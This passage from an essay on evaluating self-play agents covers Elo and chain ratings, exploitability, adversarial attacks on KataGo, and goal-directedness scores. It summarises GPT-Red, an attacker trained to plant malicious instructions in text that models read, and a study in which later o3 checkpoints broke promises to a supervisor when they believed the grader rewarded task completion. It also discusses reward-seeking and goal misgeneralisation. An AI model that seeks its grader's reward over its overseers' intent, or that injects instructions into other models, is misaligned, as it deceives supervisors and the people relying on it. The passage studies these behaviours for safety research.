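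Ratings can also determine which opponents an agent meets. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a fixed-size league of players whose Elo ratings are updated by winning margin. A league that keeps only the highest-rated players could drop a specialist that beats the current agent but loses to everyone else. The agent also trains against its own past checkpoints, which are stored separately, and against deliberately flawed players. This makes its opponents more varied.

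Attacking several checkpoints from one run produces a curve of estimated exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, with a separate attacker trained for each seat at the table. The attackers earned an average reward of about 1.0 per round against an early checkpoint (10,000 training steps) and less against later ones. The same algorithm attacked every checkpoint, so the decline is good evidence that Solly became harder for that algorithm to exploit, but weaker evidence that its true exploitability fell.

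### Self-play with language models

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 use self-play to improve a language model's general reasoning, so they measure progress mainly outside the game. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write new two-player games and trained a smaller model on them. The smaller model's reported average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 when the model learned to imitate a larger model's self-play games, and then to 64.9 with its own self-play. Most of the improvement came before the model's own self-play began.

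In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues reported that their model improved from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight reasoning benchmarks, and they gave its win rates against the version from 16 steps earlier. Chained into a rating, those win rates would add about 16 points per interval near the start, 12 at step 128 and 6 at step 384. The rating curve alone would not rule out cycling, so the benchmark scores and the games against Gemini are much better evidence that the model improved.

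Other projects also use outside tests. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one copy of a model write difficult requests and another answer them, and measures the result on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports average returns on the training games and unfamiliar ones, with separate figures for moving first and second. A version trained against fixed expert opponents did significantly worse outside its training games, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

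Benchmarks are a sensible choice when the aim is better reasoning, but they can't show whether the model keeps returning to earlier strategies within the game. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports this kind of cycling in systems where one model writes questions and another solves them. These systems reward variety only within the current batch, so the question writer can return to question types from earlier rounds. The paper also reports that training may collapse after early gains, so a single good benchmark score from early in a run is not enough to judge the run.

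Self-play can also make a language-model agent worse against outside opponents. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested an agent called TactiCrafter against built-in opponents in two competitive Minecraft games after every five episodes of self-play. In Mushroom War, its average margin improved from −8 points to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In Dash & Dine, where the opponent's strategy matters more, its margin fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20. The agent played each opponent for only one episode per test, in three repeated runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. *PillagerBench* attributes the decline to the agent adapting too closely to its own way of playing.

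Training against older opponents as well may prevent this. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used an unchanging language model to write programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in the game Core War, and applied selection to the programs. Programs evolved against just one opponent could together beat or tie 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each one alone beat only about 28% of them. The collection was far stronger than any member, as in the disc game. When each new program had to fight all the previous champions, later programs did better against the human-written ones, none of which had been used in training. This is the best evidence in this group that progress against past versions carried over to unfamiliar opponents.

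OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest range of measures. The researchers trained one language model to attack others, mainly by planting malicious instructions in text that those models read, while the defending models trained to resist. The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training as the defenders learned to block each type of attack. Like a win rate in ordinary self-play, it could not show whether either side was improving overall, so the researchers tested saved attackers against both earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, which is good evidence against cycling on the attacking side. Attackers trained against a fixed model did well against that model but worse against others.

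Wallace and colleagues tested the production model GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, against both GPT-Red and a set of older attacks written by people. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts, and none of the human attacks worked after a grading error was corrected. GPT-Red was the harder test because it could try attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test still. Further training had this effect in KataGo's case, where the patched network held off the old attacker but often lost once that attacker had trained more.

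### What each measure needs, detects and misses

| Measure | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain rating** | Matches between neighbouring checkpoints | Whether each checkpoint beats the last | Cycles and losses to older checkpoints |
| **Elo from a full tournament** | Matches between all the checkpoints | Average strength against the pool | Who beats whom, and opponents outside the pool |
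| **Worst win rate against past versions** | Matches against every earlier checkpoint | Forgetting | Unfamiliar opponents |
| **Nash average** | A reliable result for every pairing | Agents that lose to the pool's best mixture | Differences between tied agents, and opponents outside the pool |
| **Exact exploitability** | The agent's full strategy and a small enough game | The worst case, including strategies nobody has tried | Performance against ordinary opponents |
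| **Trained attacker** | A frozen agent and a lot of computation | A lower bound on exploitability | Weaknesses the attacker doesn't find |

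## Do rising ratings show that an agent pursues a stable objective?

Every measure in that table is based on game results, and an agent can win often while pursuing something that is merely correlated with winning. A rising rating alone therefore doesn't show that the agent pursues a stable objective. That conclusion needs a further argument, which is easy to get wrong because it tends to conflate three claims.

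### Three things that can stay fixed

One claim is that the designers kept the agent's reward fixed throughout training. A chess program, for example, earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss from the first day of self-play to the last. Anyone can confirm this by reading the training code, and a rating adds no further evidence.

Another claim is that training keeps raising one fixed function of the agent. This is true in a transitive game but false in the disc game, even though the reward is fixed in both. A chain rating rises in both games, so it can't distinguish them. A rating against a frozen pool is more informative, because an agent's average result against that pool is a fixed function of the agent. If that average rises, training has raised at least that function.

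A trained agent pursues a stable objective if its behaviour serves one ranking of outcomes, against any opponent and in any situation. Neither a fixed reward nor steady improvement during training guarantees this. A self-play run can cycle through strategies without overall progress even when every agent in it plays to win. Training can also steadily raise an agent's score on a fixed reward while the agent learns to pursue something else.

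Ratings measure skill, which is different from having an aim. A chess player rated 1200 may want to win just as much as one rated 2400. An agent's rating would rise if the agent had the same objective throughout training and only got better at pursuing it, but the rating would also rise if the objective formed gradually. So even if a rising rating did show that an agent has an objective, it would not show whether that objective had become more stable.

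### Cycles among strategies are not cyclic preferences

A person's preferences are cyclic if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Many philosophers consider such preferences irrational, because someone who has them would pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up with C again and less money.

The cycle in rock-paper-scissors comes from the rules, not from the players' preferences. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively may all prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. For their preferences to be cyclic, they would also have to prefer a loss to a win.

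An agent with a constant aim should change its move when its opponents change theirs, as the 40-30-30 program did in self-play. If it had kept playing paper, an observer would have had more reason to suspect that it favoured paper than that it aimed to win. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues conclude that populations in cyclic games optimise no fixed objective. This conclusion is about the path that selection takes, so every member of the population could still be playing to win.

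Ruling out cyclic preferences doesn't establish a stable objective, though. A player who wants to win and expects scissors will choose rock, and so will a program that always plays rock. The ordinary game doesn't distinguish them, because players choose without seeing each other's moves. If they could see the opponent's move first, the player who wants to win would answer rock with paper and paper with scissors, while the program would keep playing rock.

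### From a rating to an aim

Rising ratings are most convincing as evidence of a stable objective when the opponents are new to the agent. Suppose the game is largely transitive, so that an agent can't gain much by learning counters to particular styles, and each checkpoint does better than the last against varied, unfamiliar opponents. Memorised replies will rarely fit the new positions. One can then predict the agent's next move well by asking which move wins, and these predictions will improve with each checkpoint. A list of habits would have to be very long to predict the moves equally well.

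The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that this kind of predictive success justifies talk of goals. He called predicting a system's behaviour from goals and beliefs taking the *intentional stance*. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) explains that Dennett's view allows us to ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. The view doesn't require any part of the system to look like a goal.

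One output of KataGo's neural network proposes moves, and was trained to imitate the moves that KataGo's tree search settled on. Wang and colleagues report that the network is competitive with top professionals even without search. Playing this way, it doesn't explicitly compare possible continuations, so one could call its play a large collection of habits. But if the habits reliably pick winning moves, then on Dennett's account the network aims to win. The definition of a stable objective used here is also about behaviour, so habits count against a stable objective only if they stop serving the same outcome when conditions change.

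A rising rating doesn't support the argument if the rise comes from a cycle, as can happen with a chain rating, or from learning to counter familiar opponents. The attacker that beat KataGo is an extreme example of countering a familiar opponent, since beginners could beat it. Matches against unfamiliar opponents guard against both problems, and the strong version of the argument already requires them.

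Habits that coincide with winning only under training conditions are harder to rule out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, from experiments that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. A reinforcement learning agent played a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in new conditions the agent keeps its skills but uses them for an outcome that the designers didn't reward.

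Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in training, so the agent's score could not show which of the two it had learned to do. Testing it on new levels would not have shown this either, unless the coin was moved away from the right-hand end. Ratings have the same limitation. Unfamiliar opponents play differently, but the conditions that made the agent's habits lead to wins may stay the same.

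Go has a counterpart to the coin, because the player with more points wins. Suppose one move wins by 1 point for certain, while another wins by 20 points 80% of the time and loses by 10 points otherwise. A program that aims to win will choose the safe move, but one that aims for the largest margin will choose the risky move, because its average margin is 14 points. Pasqualini and colleagues trained their Go program to win by as many points as possible, and its rating climbed as an ordinary program's does. The rating counted only wins, so it could not distinguish between the two objectives. A developer could do so by testing every checkpoint on a few hundred positions like the one above.

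### Missing skill or missing aim?

The attacks on KataGo look like a counterexample to the argument from ratings, because KataGo's skill had carried over to humans, whom it had never trained against. KataGo may have been trying to win and misjudged the position, or it may never have learned to aim at winning in general and only learned patterns that win against players like itself.

We can't decide between these readings from a loss alone, because a beginner who walks into a trap in chess still wants to win. KataGo's own forecast favours the first reading, since its network predicted a win with high confidence while KataGo left its stones undefended. An agent that aims to win and believes its stones are safe would also leave them undefended.

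KataGo's design supports this reading too. Wang and colleagues describe a second output of the network that estimates the chance of winning, and the tree search uses both outputs to select moves. The programmers therefore built much of the objective into the search, and training supplied the estimates. When KataGo searched a billion positions and still chose a losing move, it was selecting for winning, but its estimate of which moves win was wrong. More search can correct a bad estimate only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates accurately.

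But the network learned its estimate from the results of self-play games. A perfect estimate would therefore be KataGo's chance of beating a copy of itself from that position, which may differ from its chance of beating anyone else. Suppose both players have the same blind spot for loops. The owner of a threatened ring might then win almost every self-play game, because the other copy would never complete the capture. The estimate would be correct for self-play, but KataGo would be selecting for something narrower than winning.

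We can test this by having KataGo play both sides from the positions in which it lost to the attacker. If the ring's owner wins nearly every game, the estimate is accurate about self-play, and the problem is what KataGo learned to predict. If the ring's owner often loses, the estimate is wrong even for games between copies of KataGo, and the problem is that KataGo lacks skill in these positions.

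Goal misgeneralisation can be tested in another way, because an agent that has learned the wrong goal should still be good at achieving it. The coin agent, for example, reached the right-hand end of the level. If KataGo were pursuing a goal other than winning, such as holding as many stones as possible until late in the game, it should achieve that goal reliably in the games it loses. It should also give up a certain win to achieve it in positions without loops. If KataGo's losses come from a failure of skill instead, we should expect neither pattern, and KataGo should choose well wherever its estimates are accurate and badly wherever they are not.

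Changing the scoring rules would also be informative. KataGo can play under more than one set of rules, and in some positions the rules determine who is ahead. An agent that aims to win should therefore play differently under different rules if it understands them, but the passing attack shows that we can't assume it does.

The current evidence suggests that a lack of skill better explains the full program's losses, mainly because its search selects moves by their estimated chance of winning. The evidence is weaker for the network without search, because its forecasts show that it can estimate who is winning, but not that its proposed moves depend on that estimate.

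### Scoring how goal-directed an agent is

MacDermott and colleagues quantified Dennett's idea as *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming the agent pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a single decision, the observer predicts that the agent will choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β stands for the agent's competence. With β = 0 the predicted behaviour is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. If π(a) is the predicted probability of the action that the agent actually takes, and there are n actions to choose from, the score is

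the largest average of ln π(a) − ln(1/n) that any value of β can give.

For a series of decisions, the score is the sum of these terms, and the expected utilities account for later decisions. MacDermott and colleagues let β vary so that an imperfect agent can still count as goal-directed.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which makes moving towards the cheese four times as likely as moving away. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

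The measure also works on a small version of the coin experiment. Suppose the mouse always runs right, and the cheese is always on the right. The mouse scores 0.69 both for getting cheese and for being on the right, so the measure can't distinguish the two goals until someone moves the cheese. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the same mouse scores 0 for getting cheese and still scores 0.69 for being on the right.

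*Agents and Devices* (2018), an older proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, also compares explanations of behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as calculating the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent and not "just a device". It gives simpler goals a higher prior probability and assumes that an agent takes the best action except for a fixed share of random choices. Suppose that a mouse is either an agent seeking cheese, which would move towards it 95% of the time after allowing for random choices, or a device that would run right 95% of the time. While the cheese is on the right, both explanations predict the same moves, so their relative odds don't change. The first time the mouse runs right with cheese on its left, the odds shift by a factor of 19 in favour of the device.

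In self-play, the opponent is part of the environment, so an agent's goal-directedness score depends on the opponent, as its rating does. The table scores each checkpoint of a rock-paper-scissors run that cycles through the three pure strategies, with winning as the goal. It uses a signed version of the measure, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as an option. The signed score is negative when an agent does worse than random play.

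| Checkpoint | Against its predecessor | Against "always rock" | Against the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always rock** | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always paper** | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| **Always scissors** | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |

The maximum score for three actions is ln 3, or 1.10. Every checkpoint appears to pursue winning perfectly when measured against its predecessor. Against "always rock", the run appears to learn to pursue winning and then to pursue losing. Against the equal mixture, every move earns the same on average, so winning predicts nothing and all three checkpoints score 0. The scores vary with the opponent even though no checkpoint has changed its aim, if it has one.

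The equal mixture scores 0 against every opponent, because the measure gives random behaviour the lowest possible score. In games such as poker, good players randomise on purpose, so a checkpoint that learned to mix its bluffs correctly could score as less goal-directed than one that bluffed predictably.

A developer could apply the measure to a self-play run by freezing a set of opponents, scoring every checkpoint against each of them for several candidate goals, and seeing which goal best predicts the checkpoint's play. In Go, the candidates might be winning, winning by a large margin, and capturing stones. If winning predicted best for every checkpoint against every opponent, that would be direct evidence of a stable objective. The size of the score would matter less, because it rises with skill even if the goal stays the same.

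The difficulty of the task affects the score too. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a small windy grid to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the region in steps, from one square to four squares along each of two edges, and computed the best policy each time. The score for reaching the region fell as the region grew, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But the score stayed high when the algorithm could search for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the goal it was rewarded for. A checkpoint that plays only weak opponents could raise the same problem, since agents with many different aims could beat them.

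All of those experiments scored ready-made policies in a grid of 40 squares, rather than checkpoints from a training run. The method also requires running many alternative policies in the environment, which MacDermott and colleagues expect to be intractable in many large problems. Leduc poker would therefore be a realistic place to start, while Go would be too large.

Two other limitations would affect a comparison of checkpoints. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if different first moves take them into different parts of the game, so a jump in the curve might reflect a new opening rather than a new objective. Scores also depend heavily on which outcomes are measured. Any agent that never randomises gets a perfect score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, while an agent that strongly pursues a goal missing from the measured outcomes may score close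 to 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reading a network's learned algorithm directly could avoid these problems, though in 2024 they considered such methods to be at an early stage.

### Changing what the agent believes it will earn

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI directly tested the aims of successive checkpoints of a large language model. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, at the expense of what users or developers want. They call this *reward-seeking*. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers, for the same reason that the coin agent looked fine in training. The researchers could not easily change what the grader rewarded, so they changed the model's beliefs about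 it.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why the researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in a prompt. A capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. When given a conflict of this kind, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and submitted code in the style users preferred. The researchers therefore trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers written as though the claim were true.

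For each comparison, the researchers made two copies of a checkpoint. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers subtracted the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first's. A positive difference means the model's style followed the grader.

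The test worked only if the grader and the users disagreed. In preliminary experiments, the documents gave only one party's preference, and the models assumed that other parties shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, so it wrote comprehensions.

To validate the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly showed that each version favored the party it had learned to please.

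They then tested several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to everything in the documents.

Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

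| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, which complicates the comparison. The researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. But the late checkpoint's honesty clearly depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, and a second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

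This is better evidence of a developing objective than any rising score. If the late checkpoint ranks outcomes by what the grader rewards, it should keep its promise under one belief and break it under the other. The developers wanted a different ranking. The researchers add that reward-seeking may depend on context, so their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested. Their definition also covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses it to protect some other goal. These two models could behave very differently without a grader.

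Reinforcement learning may have this effect only in certain models or training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear, but this was one person's project during a course, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result.

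The o3 experiments were about graders, which don't adapt to beat the model as self-play opponents do. The method could still be useful in self-play with language models, where a referee program decides who wins. Researchers could use documents to teach one copy of each checkpoint that the referee of a negotiation game rewards the larger share, and another copy that it rewards reaching a deal quickly. If the gap between the copies' behavior grew over the run and was similar against old, recent and unfamiliar opponents, that would be evidence that the model increasingly played for the referee's verdict. A Go network has no beliefs about its grader that documents could change, so for KataGo the nearest equivalent is switching the scoring rules.

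### What varied training selects for

Højmark and colleagues expect more training to make reward-seeking more common, because following the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. *Physics of RL* studies this idea with a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it can dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. The diversity required roughly follows a power law in how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

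If training covers a hundred environments equally, a trick that works in only one of them is useful in 1% of episodes, while a trait that helps everywhere earns a reward in all of them. By the same reasoning, a self-play agent that meets a hundred different styles of opponent should gain less from a counter to one style and more from working out which moves win. This suggests that population training would produce a more general aim than plain self-play, but it is a prediction from a toy model about tasks, not a finding about opponents.

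Other researchers have tried to describe this kind of selection exactly. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce *trait selection decomposition*, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation makes the change in a trait's frequency proportional to the covariance between the trait and reward, which is the trait's frequency multiplied by how far the average reward with the trait exceeds the overall average.

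In one experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking* assigned each possible output a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a trait with a chosen correlation to that quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality spread during training, and those that correlated negatively declined. The Price equation tracked both changes closely. Running to the right in the coin game could have spread the same way, since it correlated with collecting the coin. A trait that no output had at the start could neither spread nor decline, whatever its correlation with reward.

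The quality of each output in that experiment was fixed, but in self-play it depends on the opponent. Suppose the trait is playing paper, which the 40-30-30 program does 30% of the time. Against a copy that plays 40% rock, paper scores 0.1 above average, so the covariance is 0.03 and paper becomes more common. When the program later plays 40% scissors and 30% each of rock and paper, paper scores 0.1 below average against a copy, so the covariance is −0.03 and paper becomes less common. The equation is correct at both moments, but it can't predict the whole run from the first one.

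A more general trait can keep a positive covariance throughout. Suppose a few agents in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors track their opponent's most common move and play whatever beats it. They earn 0.1 a game both when rock is common and when scissors is common. As opponents shift, the preference for paper would therefore only rise and fall, while this trait would keep its advantage, at least until the opponents no longer had a most common move to exploit.

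This partly supports the argument from ratings, because changing opponents can select for behaviour that helps an agent win in general. But selection acts only on differences that show up in training games. KataGo's training games included no opponent that built loops on purpose, so an agent that could defend a loop would have gained almost no advantage from it.
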